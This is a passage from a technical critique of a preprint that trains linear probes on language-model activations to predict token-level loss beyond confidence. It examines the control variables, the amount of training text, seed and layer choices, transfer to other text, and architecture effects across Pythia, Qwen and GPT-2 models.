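| 0.30 | 3.50 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1 |

At 95% confidence, the label marks whether the model's top token was wrong. At 30%, the top token was wrong in both of the last two rows, but only the row where the actual next token was one the model had considered very unlikely is labeled 1. The probe therefore learns to detect losses that are high *for that level of confidence*, which is not quite the same as detecting errors. Carmichael calls the target "decision quality" and says that it does not measure correct reasoning or truth.

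The next step is to train a linear probe to predict these labels from the activations of one layer. The smallest GPT-2 has 768-dimensional activations, so its probe has 769 parameters. Carmichael found that probes with different random starting weights agreed more closely when trained on yes-or-no labels than when trained to predict how far each loss was above or below its expected value. Yes-or-no labels also keep a few tokens with very large losses from dominating the training.

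The last step is to score the probe on text it has not seen. The score, called the confidence-controlled correlation, is the partial rank correlation between the probe's output and the actual loss, controlling for max softmax probability and activation norm.

The test controls for confidence a second time because the labels still depend on it, even after the regression. The regression makes the *average* gap between actual and expected loss zero, but the share of tokens above the line can still vary with confidence. If the model in the example is calibrated, only 5% of its tokens at 95% confidence are labeled 1, because only 5% of them are wrong. At 30% confidence, the share can be far larger. A probe could therefore predict the labels fairly well by reading confidence, and the second control discounts that part of its performance.

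### Why activation norm is a control

A probe's weighted sum depends directly on the length of the activation:

$$w \cdot h = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the activation. If one activation points in the same direction as another but is a hundred times longer, its weighted sum is a hundred times larger.

Differences this large do occur. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a few tokens have extreme values in a few fixed dimensions. In LLaMA2-7B, these tokens are the first token of the text and the first full stop or newline. In some other models, they include words like "and" and "of". According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the activations of such tokens can be hundreds or even thousands of times as large as those of other tokens.

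*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains why the first token is almost always one of them. Attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from other positions, can only draw on the current token and those before it. The first token has nothing before it, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt, which pushes it towards the extreme values whatever the word is.

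A model also tends to predict badly after the first token, because it has only one token of context. Extreme norms can therefore coincide with high losses, and a probe could improve its score by recognising the start of a text. Controlling for the norm is meant to prevent this. Ranking the norms also helps, because a norm a thousand times larger than the others still only gets the top rank. But the regression that creates the labels uses raw norms, so a few extreme tokens can largely determine the coefficient $c$. The regression may then barely control for the norm among ordinary tokens.

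The norm also affects the model's confidence. Before computing the logits, a transformer rescales the final activation to a standard size. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how some models use this step to lower their confidence. In GPT-2 Small, the output matrix maps about a dozen directions in the final activation to almost zero. "Entropy neurons" in the last layer write nearly all of their output into these directions, which makes the activation longer without directly changing any logit. The rescaling then shrinks the whole vector, including the part that determines the logits.

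In the first example, about the capital of Australia, the logits were 5, 2 and 0, which gave "Sydney" a probability of 95%. If entropy neurons double the length of the activation, the rescaling halves the logits to 2.5, 1 and 0, and the probability of "Sydney" falls to 77%. The order of the three cities stays the same, so the model gives the same answer with less confidence.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing individual neurons at their average value and measuring how much the loss changed, first normally and then with the rescaling factor held constant. Holding the factor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, it shrank the change in loss substantially, in some cases to a small fraction of its original size, so these neurons work largely through the norm. The researchers found similar neurons in other models, including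 LLaMA2 7B.

The experiment concerns the last layer, though, and most of Carmichael's probes read earlier layers, where the norm may not have the same function. Max softmax probability also already reflects any effect the norm has on the model's top probability. The norm control is therefore best seen as a precaution. In the smallest GPT-2, adding it to the control for max softmax probability lowered the correlation only from 0.283 to 0.282.

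### How much text the probe needs

Carmichael trains the probes on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles already split into training, validation and test sets. Models with longer activations need more text because the probe has more weights to fit. The standard amount is 350 tokens per activation dimension, or about 270,000 tokens for the smallest GPT-2 and 1.8 million for Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 5,120 dimensions.

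The standard amount of text is too little for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a much smaller model from the same family, with 896 dimensions. Carmichael trained probes on seven amounts of text, from 150 to 1,000 tokens per dimension. Below 450, the score stayed between 0.145 and 0.153. It rose to 0.215 at 600, 0.232 at 800 and 0.248 at 1,000. Carmichael treats scores up to 0.15 as hardly distinguishable from no signal, so the standard amount would have made this model appear to have almost none. The main results for this model use 600 tokens per dimension.

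At 150 tokens per dimension, the standard deviation across probes was only 0.005, compared with 0.020 at 600, so the less accurate result looked more precise. The spread was small because all the probes were trained on the same insufficient text and reached much the same poor solution.

The score was also still rising at 1,000 tokens per dimension, so 0.215 is not the highest score a linear probe can reach on this model. A low score elsewhere could also come from too little training text. For Qwen 2.5 14B, going from 68 to 350 tokens per dimension raised the score only from 0.194 to 0.214, but two points are too few to tell whether the curve has levelled off. Running the same seven-point sweep on every model would make comparisons between them much more reliable.

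### Seeds and layers

Each of Carmichael's main scores is an average over several probes, usually seven, with different random seeds, which determine their starting weights. Fitting a linear probe to yes-or-no labels is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a false optimum. Probes with different starting weights should therefore end up nearly the same if they train for long enough.

In the smallest GPT-2, twenty probes trained from different random starts scored between 0.279 and 0.284, with a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 0.2817 to 0.2827. Carmichael notes that this interval reflects only the random start, since the text and activations were held fixed. It does not show how much the score would change with other Wikipedia articles. Resampling whole documents gives a better estimate of that variation, and for Qwen 2.5 7B it produced an interval of 0.215 to 0.270, about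 fifty times as wide. This interval comes from a different model and from only 30 resamples, too few to place its ends precisely, but it reflects the uncertainty more realistically.

Comparing seeds can still reveal problems with training. Four of the seven probes on Qwen 2.5 14B scored around 0.185 and the other three around 0.251. The reported mean of 0.214 is close to neither group. Training these probes is a convex problem, which should not produce two separate answers, so some of them probably stopped training too early.

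Choosing the layer with the highest score can inflate a result, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 12 layers all had a true score of 0.10 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest of the 12 scores would be about 0.13 on average. Carmichael therefore chooses the layer with one seed and reports the average over seven other seeds at that layer.

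This protects against choosing a layer because of a lucky initialization, but both stages use the same validation text, so a layer that happens to suit those articles will keep its advantage. The test split of WikiText-103 gives a better estimate of how much this inflates the scores. Across 11 models, test scores differed from validation scores by 5.2% on average, and eight of the 11 were lower. The largest drop was for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 0.275 to 0.236. The ranking of the models did not change.

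In most models, the exact layer matters little. The scores of the three best layers differed by less than 0.015 in every model except Google's small open model Gemma 3 1B. This explains why GPT-2's best layer was the eighth in one of Carmichael's experiments (0.290) and the eleventh in another (0.282).

### Whether the test is circular

The procedure uses confidence and norm twice, first to create the labels and then to score the probe. This reuse doesn't by itself guarantee a good score, because the probe's only input is activations and it has to predict losses on new text. If the activations held no information about loss beyond the controls, and the controls worked perfectly, the score would be about zero.

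The results can be misleading if the controls for confidence are imperfect. If the relationship between loss and confidence is curved and the regression line runs too low at both ends, very confident and very unconfident tokens will get the label 1 too often. A probe can learn this pattern just by reconstructing confidence, and the final scoring may not remove all of it because it is also linear.

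Carmichael ran several checks in response to the circularity problem, and they differ in how much they say about this danger.

Carmichael trained probes for the smallest GPT-2 on randomly reordered labels. The average score over ten reorderings was 0.014, with a standard deviation of 0.019, against 0.292 for the real labels. The procedure evidently doesn't give every probe a high score. But shuffling breaks every link between activations and labels, including any through leftover confidence, so a probe that had learned only the curved pattern would also drop to zero.

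The check still shows how large a score can arise by chance. In Pythia 1.4B, a model from a research suite, the shuffled scores ranged from −0.059 to 0.051, so a score of 0.05 from that model would mean very little.

An untrained probe, with random weights, shows whether almost any weighted sum of the activations would correlate with the loss. In most of the models Carmichael tested, its score was within 0.06 of zero. In Gemma 3 1B it was 0.213, more than half of the trained probe's 0.388. Carmichael attributes this high score to the geometry of that model's activations. Without this check, Gemma 3 1B would have appeared to have the strongest signal of the 13 models in the main comparison.

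A near-zero score from one random, untrained probe is weaker evidence than it looks. Reversing the sign of every weight reverses the sign of the score, so random probes average zero in any model. The spread of their scores around zero is more informative, and measuring it takes many random probes per model.

Carmichael also fitted the regression on different documents from the ones used to train the probe. None of the four models tested this way moved between the group with a clear signal and the group with almost none, so the result is unlikely to depend on peculiarities of the training documents. But a regression with three coefficients and hundreds of thousands of tokens could hardly have fitted such peculiarities anyway. Nor does the check show whether a straight line is the right shape, because a wrong shape would also be wrong on other documents.

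**Simple activation statistics.** Four hand-designed summaries of GPT-2's activations scored between −0.110 and −0.002, which Carmichael takes as evidence that the target is not trivial to predict. Two of the four could not have succeeded. One was the activation norm, which is itself a control. The other was the sum of the squared activations, which is the square of the norm and so ranks tokens in the same order.

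The best evidence against the curved pattern comes from a different experiment, in which Carmichael replaced the straight-line control with a small neural network, which can fit curves, to predict loss from confidence (max softmax probability) and norm. GPT-2's score stayed at 0.289, so leftover confidence probably doesn't explain the result in that model.

The probe could still be using other features of the output distribution, such as its entropy. A simulation could measure how much these contribute to the score. At each position, it would keep the real context, sample a substitute next token from the model's output probabilities, and compute the loss on that token. The model's probabilities are exactly correct for these substitutes, so any score that remained after running the whole procedure on the simulated losses would come from the shape of the output distribution or a flaw in the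 controls. This baseline would be more demanding than shuffled labels because it preserves the relationship between confidence and loss that causes the problem.

### Moving the probe to other text

Carmichael also tested two sets of probes on C4, a large collection of web pages. The first set had already been trained on Wikipedia, and the second was trained on C4. The second set should do better, since those probes learn from the same kind of text they are scored on.

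| Model | Trained and scored on WikiText | Trained on WikiText, scored on C4 | Trained and scored on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.190 | −0.021 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.191 | −0.029 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.159 | −0.046 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.041 | −0.033 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.155 | −0.010 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.300 | 0.192 | 0.223 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.388 | 0.444 | 0.457 |

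Excluding Gemma, which had a high untrained score, the Wikipedia probes kept between 45% and 75% of their score when tested on C4. This is good evidence that they had learned more than patterns specific to Wikipedia articles. But training probes on C4 itself failed in five of the seven models.

Carmichael counts this failure among the answers to the circularity problem, because it shows that the labels do not produce a signal everywhere. That is true, but the failure also shows that the training procedure can miss information that is in the activations. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the linear probe trained on Wikipedia scores 0.191 on C4. Training on C4 could have found the same weights, but it found weights that score −0.029.

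Carmichael's explanation is that C4 is messier than Wikipedia, which makes the labels noisier. If so, more training text should help, and a sweep like the one on Qwen 2.5 0.5B could test this. Alternatively, the regression line may fit C4 badly, so the labels there depend more on confidence. The probes would then learn mainly to reconstruct confidence, and the scoring would remove nearly everything they had learned. Measuring how strongly the C4 labels correlate with confidence would help decide between the two explanations.

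Either way, a score near zero does not show that a model's activations lack the signal. Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B both have a clear signal on Wikipedia, but testing them only on C4 would have suggested they had none.

Scores also vary a great deal between kinds of text, even with the same model and probe, so a single score applies only to the kind of text it was measured on. The GPT-2 probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.290 on Wikipedia, 0.539 on Python code and 0.086 on OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages. Carmichael suggests that the probe picks up how predictable the structure is at each point, for instance whether the code is about to close a bracket. If that's right, part of the score on code comes from recognising types of token, which may be of little help in finding the mistakes that matter to a user.

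### A checklist for judging someone else's test

- **Controls.** The scores appear both with and without a control for confidence. A good test also controls for entropy, or for everything in the output, and allows for curved relationships.
- **Training text.** The score has levelled off as the amount of training text grows, and it has done so for each model in a comparison.
- **Error bars.** The intervals come from resampling documents. If they come only from random seeds, they say almost nothing about how the result would hold up on new text.
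- **Layer choice.** The researchers chose the layer on different text from the text behind the reported score.
- **Baselines.** Probes with shuffled labels and *many* untrained probes score close to zero in the same model, and the real score lies well outside their range.
- **Other text.** The probe works on a second kind of text, and training on that text works too. If only one of the two succeeds, a negative result for any model deserves suspicion.
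- **Target.** "Error" means something the reader cares about. A loss above the expected value can occur when the model's top token was a perfectly sensible continuation and the author simply chose another word.

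## How much of the signal survives

Across the 14 models from six families that Carmichael compared, controlling for max softmax probability and activation norm removes an average of 60.3% of a probe's raw correlation with loss. The share removed ranges from 43.8% for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to 75.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Stronger controls remove more, and a probe trained in the ordinary way would probably also lose more of its correlation.

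### What the percentage measures

The calculation subtracts each model's confidence-controlled correlation from its raw correlation, divides the difference by the raw correlation, and averages the results over all models. GPT-2's result is (0.514 − 0.289) / 0.514, or 43.8%.

The first version of the preprint reported an average loss of 57.7% across 13 models. Gemma 3 1B, whose untrained probe had a suspiciously high score of 0.213, lost only 21.1% and pulled the average down. The other 12 models lost between 48.6% and 75.8%, with an average of 60.8%, which is close to the later figure. Five of the 13 models belonged to the Qwen 2.5 family, but averaging within each family first gives a similar result of about 55%.

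Carmichael concludes that raw scores overstate the signal that confidence does not explain "by a factor of two to three". The average loss of 60.3% corresponds to a factor of 2.5, but the factor ranges from 1.8 for GPT-2 to 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, so dividing a model's raw score by 2.5 does not reliably estimate how much of its signal would survive.

As in the earlier GPT-2 example, the overlap with confidence is larger when measured by explained variance than by correlation. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the raw correlation is 0.650, so the probe alone explains 42% of the variance in the loss ranks. The controls reduce the correlation by 63%, to 0.240, so the probe can add at most $0.240^2$, or 5.8 percentage points, to the variance the controls explain. At least 86% of the variance the probe explains is therefore shared with the controls.

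### Which probe lost 60.3%

The raw correlation very likely comes from the probe that Carmichael trains on confidence-adjusted labels, rather than from an ordinary probe trained to predict loss. The preprint describes no other linear probe, and Carmichael's published code takes the raw and controlled correlations from the same set of results for each model. The 60.3% therefore probably applies to a probe whose training labels already discouraged it from using confidence.

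Without this restriction, an ordinary probe would use confidence freely, which would raise its raw correlation with loss but not the part that survives the controls. The earlier GPT-2 example assumed a correlation of −0.62 between confidence and loss. With that value, the best weighted sum of confidence and the adjusted probe's score would have a raw correlation of 0.66 with loss. Its confidence-controlled correlation would still be 0.289, because controlling for confidence removes whatever confidence added to the score. The controls would then remove 56% of the raw correlation, up from 44%.

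A real probe's imperfect estimate of confidence could also lower the surviving correlation below 0.289. Therefore, 60.3% is probably an underestimate for ordinary probes trained on loss. Training such a probe on the same activations and applying the same controls would show whether it is.

Carmichael extends the conclusion to published probes that predict errors, but many of those are trained on right-or-wrong labels rather than loss. Among tokens the model predicts correctly, loss still varies with confidence, but the label is always the same. Confidence may therefore account for a smaller share of what those probes detect. The 60.3% figure is a good reason to run the control on them, but readers can't use it to correct the published results.

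### The effect of each control

Carmichael reports the effect of each control for three models:

| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Activation norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Max softmax probability and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Max softmax probability, norm and output entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

The standard controls remove 39% of Pythia 410M's raw correlation. This figure can fall below the range for the 14 models because they don't include the Pythia family. Pythia 410M is also an exception to a pattern Carmichael describes, in which controlling for confidence removes a larger share of the signal from models whose surviving signal is weaker.

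#### Activation norm

Norm alone explains almost none of the correlation in GPT-2 or Qwen. In Pythia, controlling for norm raises the correlation from 0.175 to 0.212. This can happen if norm affects the probe's score but is nearly unrelated to loss, because controlling for it then removes noise from the score. For example, if norm had a correlation of 0.56 with the score and none with loss, the partial correlation would be $0.175/\sqrt{1-0.56^2}$, or about 0.21.

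Adding norm to an analysis that already controls for max softmax probability also makes little difference. The correlation changes from 0.236 to 0.240 in Qwen and from 0.092 to 0.107 in Pythia. Max softmax probability therefore accounts for nearly all of the drop that Carmichael attributes to the two standard controls.

In GPT-2, activation norm had a partial correlation with loss of −0.002, but norm was one of the controls, so this value had to be close to zero. Two other simple statistics provide a fairer test. The share of active dimensions had a partial correlation of −0.057, and activation entropy, which reflects how evenly the activation is spread over its dimensions, had one of −0.110.

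Carmichael counts all of these as failures because none is positive. But a monitor can reverse the sign of a statistic, so −0.110 is as useful as +0.110. Its magnitude is more than a third of the trained probe's 0.282 in the same comparison. These simple statistics miss most of the probe's signal, but activation entropy may capture some of it.

#### Output entropy

Adding output entropy to the standard controls removes 27% of the correlation they left in GPT-2, 57% in Qwen and 67% in Pythia. The total loss is then 59%, 84% and 80% of the raw correlation, an average of 74%, compared with 49% under the standard controls alone.

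In Qwen, the remaining correlation is 0.103. This is about the same as Pythia 410M's correlation under the *standard* controls, which Carmichael classes as almost no signal. The cutoff for that class was chosen for the standard controls, so it does not automatically apply here. Still, at this correlation, the probe explains at most about 1 percentage point more of the variance in loss ranks than the three controls explain alone. In GPT-2, it explains at most 4.5 points more.

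### Which result should be the headline

The standard controls are the right choice for a monitor that receives only the top token's probability. They also have the broadest evidence, since the 60.3% figure covers all 14 models.

The comparison should include entropy to support the wider claim that activations reveal something the output does not. Entropy comes from the same probabilities as max softmax probability and takes almost no compute. As shown earlier, a probe that reads only entropy can pass the standard test even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Carmichael acknowledges that GPT-2's probe partly reads the shape of the output distribution, and the drop in Qwen suggests this effect can be larger in other models.

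The loss after controlling for max softmax probability, norm and entropy would therefore be the better headline figure. It is 59% to 84% in the three models in the table, which are too few for a reliable average. Until the same figure is available for the other models, the 60.3% is best read as a minimum.

### A curved control for confidence

Carmichael also used a small neural network to control for nonlinear effects of max softmax probability and norm. In the current version of the preprint, this leaves a correlation of 0.319 in GPT-2, slightly higher than the 0.289 under the standard controls. The correlations in Qwen (0.259) and Pythia (0.120) are also slightly higher than under the standard controls.

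The network can represent any reasonable recalibration of a model's confidence, and no such recalibration removes the signal in these three models. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, using the network reduced the correlation from 0.091 to −0.005, so the little signal this model appeared to have may have come entirely from the shape of the control.

The increase in the other three models also shows that a more flexible control is not always stricter. The network learns to predict the loss, whereas the standard analysis fits the ranks of the loss. A prediction that is accurate for large losses can be less useful for ranking ordinary ones. The network also receives only two numbers, so it cannot account for entropy or anything else in the output distribution.

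### Controlling for the final layer

Carmichael's output-controlled correlation is an attempt to remove everything the output could reveal about loss. It uses the activation at the last layer, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Record the last-layer activation and the loss for every token in the probe's training text.
2. Train a small network, with one hidden layer of 64 units, to predict the loss from that activation.
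3. Run the network on new text to get a predicted loss $\hat{\ell}_{\text{final}}$ for every token.
4. Compute the partial rank correlation between the probe's score and the actual loss, controlling for this prediction as well as for max softmax probability $m$ and activation norm.

In the notation used earlier, the result is

$$r_{\text{OC}} = \rho(s,\ell \mid m, \lVert h\rVert, \hat{\ell}_{\text{final}})$$

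If the network predicted loss from the last layer as well as possible, a probe that only repeated information from that layer would score close to zero. The actual scores were 0.140 for GPT-2 124M and 0.137 for Qwen 2.5 7B, about half of each model's confidence-controlled correlation.

Carmichael also varied the size of the network for Qwen. In this experiment, the output-controlled correlation was 0.129 with 64 hidden units and 0.130 with 512. Carmichael concludes that the size of the network does not limit the control, and that the middle layers contain information about errors that cannot be recovered from the output.

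### Is the remaining signal independent of the output?

The last-layer activation determines the output. Someone with the full set of output probabilities could also, in principle, reconstruct almost all of the rescaled activation, because GPT-2 computes about 50,000 logits from only 768 numbers. Controlling perfectly for the last layer would therefore be practically the same as controlling for the whole output.

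But a 64-unit network is an imperfect control. A positive output-controlled correlation shows only that the middle-layer probe detected information that the network missed. That information may have disappeared before the last layer, because later layers can overwrite what earlier ones wrote, or it may still be there and the 64-unit network failed to learn it.

In Qwen, at least some of the correlation that remains after controlling for the network's prediction is probably information that the output contains but the network missed. Adding entropy to the standard controls leaves 43% of the confidence-controlled correlation (0.103 of 0.240), while adding the network's prediction leaves 54% (0.137 of 0.255, from a separate measurement). Entropy is fully determined by the last-layer activation, so a network that had learned everything this activation reveals about expected loss should have removed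 at least as much as entropy did. In GPT-2, the network removed more than entropy, leaving 0.140 compared with 0.211.

A larger network does not necessarily solve the problem. In the first version of the preprint, Carmichael widened the network in proportion to the model, and the output-controlled correlation for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, rose from 0.174 to 0.211. A wider network can represent everything a narrower one can, so it should have been at least as good a control, but it seems to have been harder to train. The constant result for Qwen between 64 and 512 units may also reflect a limit in the training, such as too little text or the wrong target.

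The network is at a disadvantage because it learns to predict raw loss, much of which depends on confidence, and the analysis already controls for confidence. The probe learns from labels adjusted to direct it to the remainder. The network may therefore miss a small signal in the last layer that a probe trained on the adjusted labels would find.

GPT-2's last layer contains a signal that output confidence misses. The linear probe on layer 11, the last of the 12 layers that Carmichael numbers from 0, has a confidence-controlled correlation of 0.282, compared with 0.290 for the best middle layer. The two probes might detect different things, which could be tested by adding the last-layer probe's score to the controls. If little of the middle-layer correlation remained, the middle-layer probe would have been using information that the model still had when it computed its output.

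Conditional probing with the last-layer activation as the baseline would be a more thorough test. If adding the middle-layer activation consistently improved predictions on new text, that would be strong evidence that the middle layer adds information. The evidence so far supports the claim that a linear probe on a middle layer adds information to max softmax probability and to one small network trained on the last layer, which is narrower than Carmichael's claim.

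### What the surviving signal might consist of

Carmichael also divided the raw signal among four possible explanations: max softmax probability, output entropy, token frequency and how typical the activation is. Token frequency is the logarithm of how often the token occurs in the probe's training text. Typicality is the activation's distance from the average activation, scaled by how much activations vary in each direction.

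The four controls overlap, so how much each one reduces the correlation depends on which others are already in the analysis. Carmichael therefore averaged each control's contribution over all 24 possible orders of adding them, a method called Shapley decomposition. With only two controls, for example, if confidence removed 40% of the correlation when added first and 10% when added after entropy, its average contribution would be 25%.

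Together, the four controls account for about 67% of the raw correlation, leaving about 33% unexplained. Each control's contribution varies with the order in which the controls are added, but the total is always the same because every order starts with no controls and ends with all four. The stability of the total, which Carmichael notes, is therefore not evidence that the result is robust.

The contributions of the individual controls are hard to reconcile with the other results. Carmichael reports that confidence contributes between −2% and 26%, and entropy between 5% and 36%, depending on the order of the controls. But in the control-by-control table, norm alone removes nothing from GPT-2's correlation, while norm and max softmax probability together remove 44%. Max softmax probability should therefore contribute about 44% when it comes first, which is well above the reported maximum of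 26% for confidence. The decomposition may have used a different probe or layer, but as reported it doesn't reliably estimate how much each control explains.

If the 67% also refers to GPT-2, controlling for token frequency and typicality adds little, because max softmax probability, norm and entropy already remove 59% of that model's correlation (64% in the first version). Carmichael also found that bigram surprisal, which measures how unexpected a token is given only the one before it, did not explain the remainder. So the probe is probably not just recognising rare words or unusual word pairs. But the remaining 33% has not been shown to be independent of the output, because max softmax probability and entropy are only two summaries of the output.

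### Where the probe direction lies

Carmichael compared the direction of the probe's weights in GPT-2 with the principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. The cosine between the probe's direction and the largest component was 0.002, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. The ten largest components together captured 3.7% of the probe's direction. Carmichael concludes that the signal lies in a part of the activation space where activations vary little.

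These numbers are weak evidence for that conclusion, because almost any direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to a given component. The typical cosine for a random direction is about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, and ten components would capture about 10/768, or 1.3%, of the random direction's squared length. If the 3.7% is measured the same way, the probe direction overlaps with the ten largest components almost three times as much as a random direction would.

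The weights can also understate how much a high-variance dimension contributes to the score. A dimension with a standard deviation of 100 and a weight of 0.01 changes the score as much as one with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1, but contributes only a ten-thousandth as much to the squared length of the probe direction. A better measure would be the share of the score's variance that comes from each principal component.

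Carmichael's other evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation with a few features from a large set. A probe on 24,576 such features scored 0.255, which is 88% of the 0.290 scored by the probe on the original activations. The autoencoder may have discarded part of the signal because it was trained to reproduce the most prominent parts of the activation. But a probe with so many inputs also needs more data. If Carmichael used the standard 270,000 tokens, the probe had only about 11 tokens per feature, compared with 350 per dimension for the ordinary probe.

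In another experiment, Carmichael tested whether GPT-2 uses the probe direction by removing it from the activations at layer 8, which raised the average loss by 0.010. Removing a random direction had about half that effect, while removing a direction associated with confidence had 57 times as much. Strengthening the probe direction lowered the loss by 0.013 on tokens that the probe had flagged and by 0.004 on the others. The direction therefore seems to have a small influence on the model's predictions, mostly on tokens that the probe flags, so the probe is useful mainly as a diagnostic tool.

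### How far to trust the numbers

All these measurements come from one author, who tested fairly small open models, mainly on Wikipedia text. The largest model in the first version of the preprint, Qwen 2.5 14B, has 14 billion parameters. Carmichael says it is unknown whether the signal persists in the most advanced models.

An April 2026 release by Carmichael carried a warning that its results might be incomplete or incorrect. Between the first version of the preprint and the current one, the raw correlation for GPT-2 fell from 0.549 to 0.514, the confidence-controlled correlation rose from 0.282 to 0.289, and the output-controlled correlation rose from 0.099 to 0.140. The last change is about five times the standard deviation of 0.008 across the first version's three probes, so the variation between seeds greatly understated the uncertainty.

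Confidence accounts for much of the raw signal in every version and every family tested, as one would expect from the arithmetic of loss. How much of the signal is independent of the output is much less certain, because the estimate depends heavily on the choice of control.

Carmichael has published the code and the results for each model, so anyone can recompute the 60.3% without a GPU. Checking the measurements behind it would require running the models again. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published independent replication.

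## Why the surviving signal differs between models

Controlling for confidence leaves a clear signal in some models and almost none in others. The confidence-controlled correlation is 0.313 for Mistral 7B but only 0.093 for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about the same size. Carmichael attributes such differences mainly to architecture, meaning the number of layers, the number of attention heads per layer and the width (the number of values in each activation). An earlier title of the preprint said only that architecture "predicts" the signal. Carmichael changed this to "determines" in the release that added a comparison of Pythia models, so the causal claim depends largely on that comparison.

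### The Pythia comparison

The Pythia suite has models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They share training text, a tokenizer and a type of optimizer, but the learning rate and batch size change with model size. Carmichael also tested a second 1.4B model, whose developers had removed duplicate documents from the training text.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Width | Score | Output-controlled correlation |
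|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, deduplicated | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

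All three models with 24 layers and 16 heads score about 0.10, and the other six score between 0.21 and 0.38. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Pythia 1B scores 0.246 even though it is between the 410M and 1.4B models in size and has the same width as the 1.4B model. Probing a different layer doesn't raise the scores of the 410M and 1.4B models, which stay near 0.10 at every depth.

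The output-controlled correlation is lowest in the same three models. Carmichael takes this as evidence that these models have also lost the information their output doesn't contain. But both measures use the same probe, and a probe with little signal left after the standard controls will rarely have much left after also controlling for output.

The Pythia models with 24 layers are the same ones that have 16 heads, so the comparison can't show which of the two matters. Neither has a steady effect, since models with 16 or 32 layers score well, as do models with 12 or 32 heads. Depth relative to width doesn't explain the pattern either, because the 70M and 1.4B models both have one layer for every 85 dimensions but score 0.301 and 0.106. If architecture is the cause, something must make 24 layers with 16 heads worse than both smaller and larger combinations, and Carmichael has not identified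 what.

Carmichael supports the pattern with a permutation test. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight sizes, the pair with 24 layers and 16 heads produces the largest gap in average score between the chosen models and the rest, so p = 1/28, or 0.036, the smallest value the test allows. The two lowest-scoring models always produce the largest gap, whatever their architecture, so the p-value means little unless Carmichael singled out this pair before seeing the scores.

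The two lowest scores would fall on models with matching layer and head counts about 7% of the time by chance, because 2 of the 28 pairs match (410M with 1.4B, and 2.8B with 6.9B). Adding the deduplicated model lowers Carmichael's p-value to 0.012, but that model is nearly a repeat of the 1.4B model, so it isn't an independent example of the architecture.

### Whether a better probe would find the signal

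The probe for Pythia 410M may have had too little training text. The standard amount of 350 tokens per dimension comes to about 358,000 tokens for this model. Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which is slightly narrower, showed a clear signal only with more than 403,000 tokens. If Pythia 410M had the standard amount, this comparison is evidence against Carmichael's claim that the low-scoring models had enough text.

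Pythia 160M scored 0.382 with even less text, so the amount a probe needs varies between models. Lack of text is a less likely explanation for Pythia 1.4B, whose standard amount is about 717,000 tokens. Testing several amounts of text on both models would settle the question. The seeds for Pythia 410M agree closely, and Carmichael calls this the tightest measurement in the preprint. That agreement doesn't show that the probes had enough text, because the Qwen probes also agreed closely when they had too little.

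A linear probe could also miss information because it only computes a weighted sum of activations. Carmichael therefore trained two-layer probes, which have one hidden layer and can detect nonlinear patterns. For each model, Carmichael tried 12 combinations of settings, chose the one that performed best on validation text, and scored it on test text.

| Model | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
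| Pythia 410M | 0.126 | 0.139 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.129 | 0.172 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, first layer | 0.088 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, last layer | 0.104 | 0.147 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.219 | 0.254 |
| GPT-2 124M | 0.293 | 0.339 |

The two-layer probes raised most models' scores by a few hundredths, including those that already scored well, so the gap between models remained. Pythia 1.4B rose above 0.15 but stayed below 0.21, which are Carmichael's cutoffs for almost no signal and a clear signal. A simple nonlinear pattern within one layer is therefore unlikely to account for the missing signal. But these probes read only one layer at one token position, so they could not detect information spread over several layers or positions.

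### How the signal changes during training

Pythia's developers also released checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at different points in its training. Carmichael repeated the whole procedure on ten checkpoints of the 1B and 1.4B models, training new probes each time.

| Training step | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 2,000 | 0.288 | 0.231 |
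| 4,000 | 0.226 | 0.254 |
| 8,000 | 0.242 | 0.156 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (final) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

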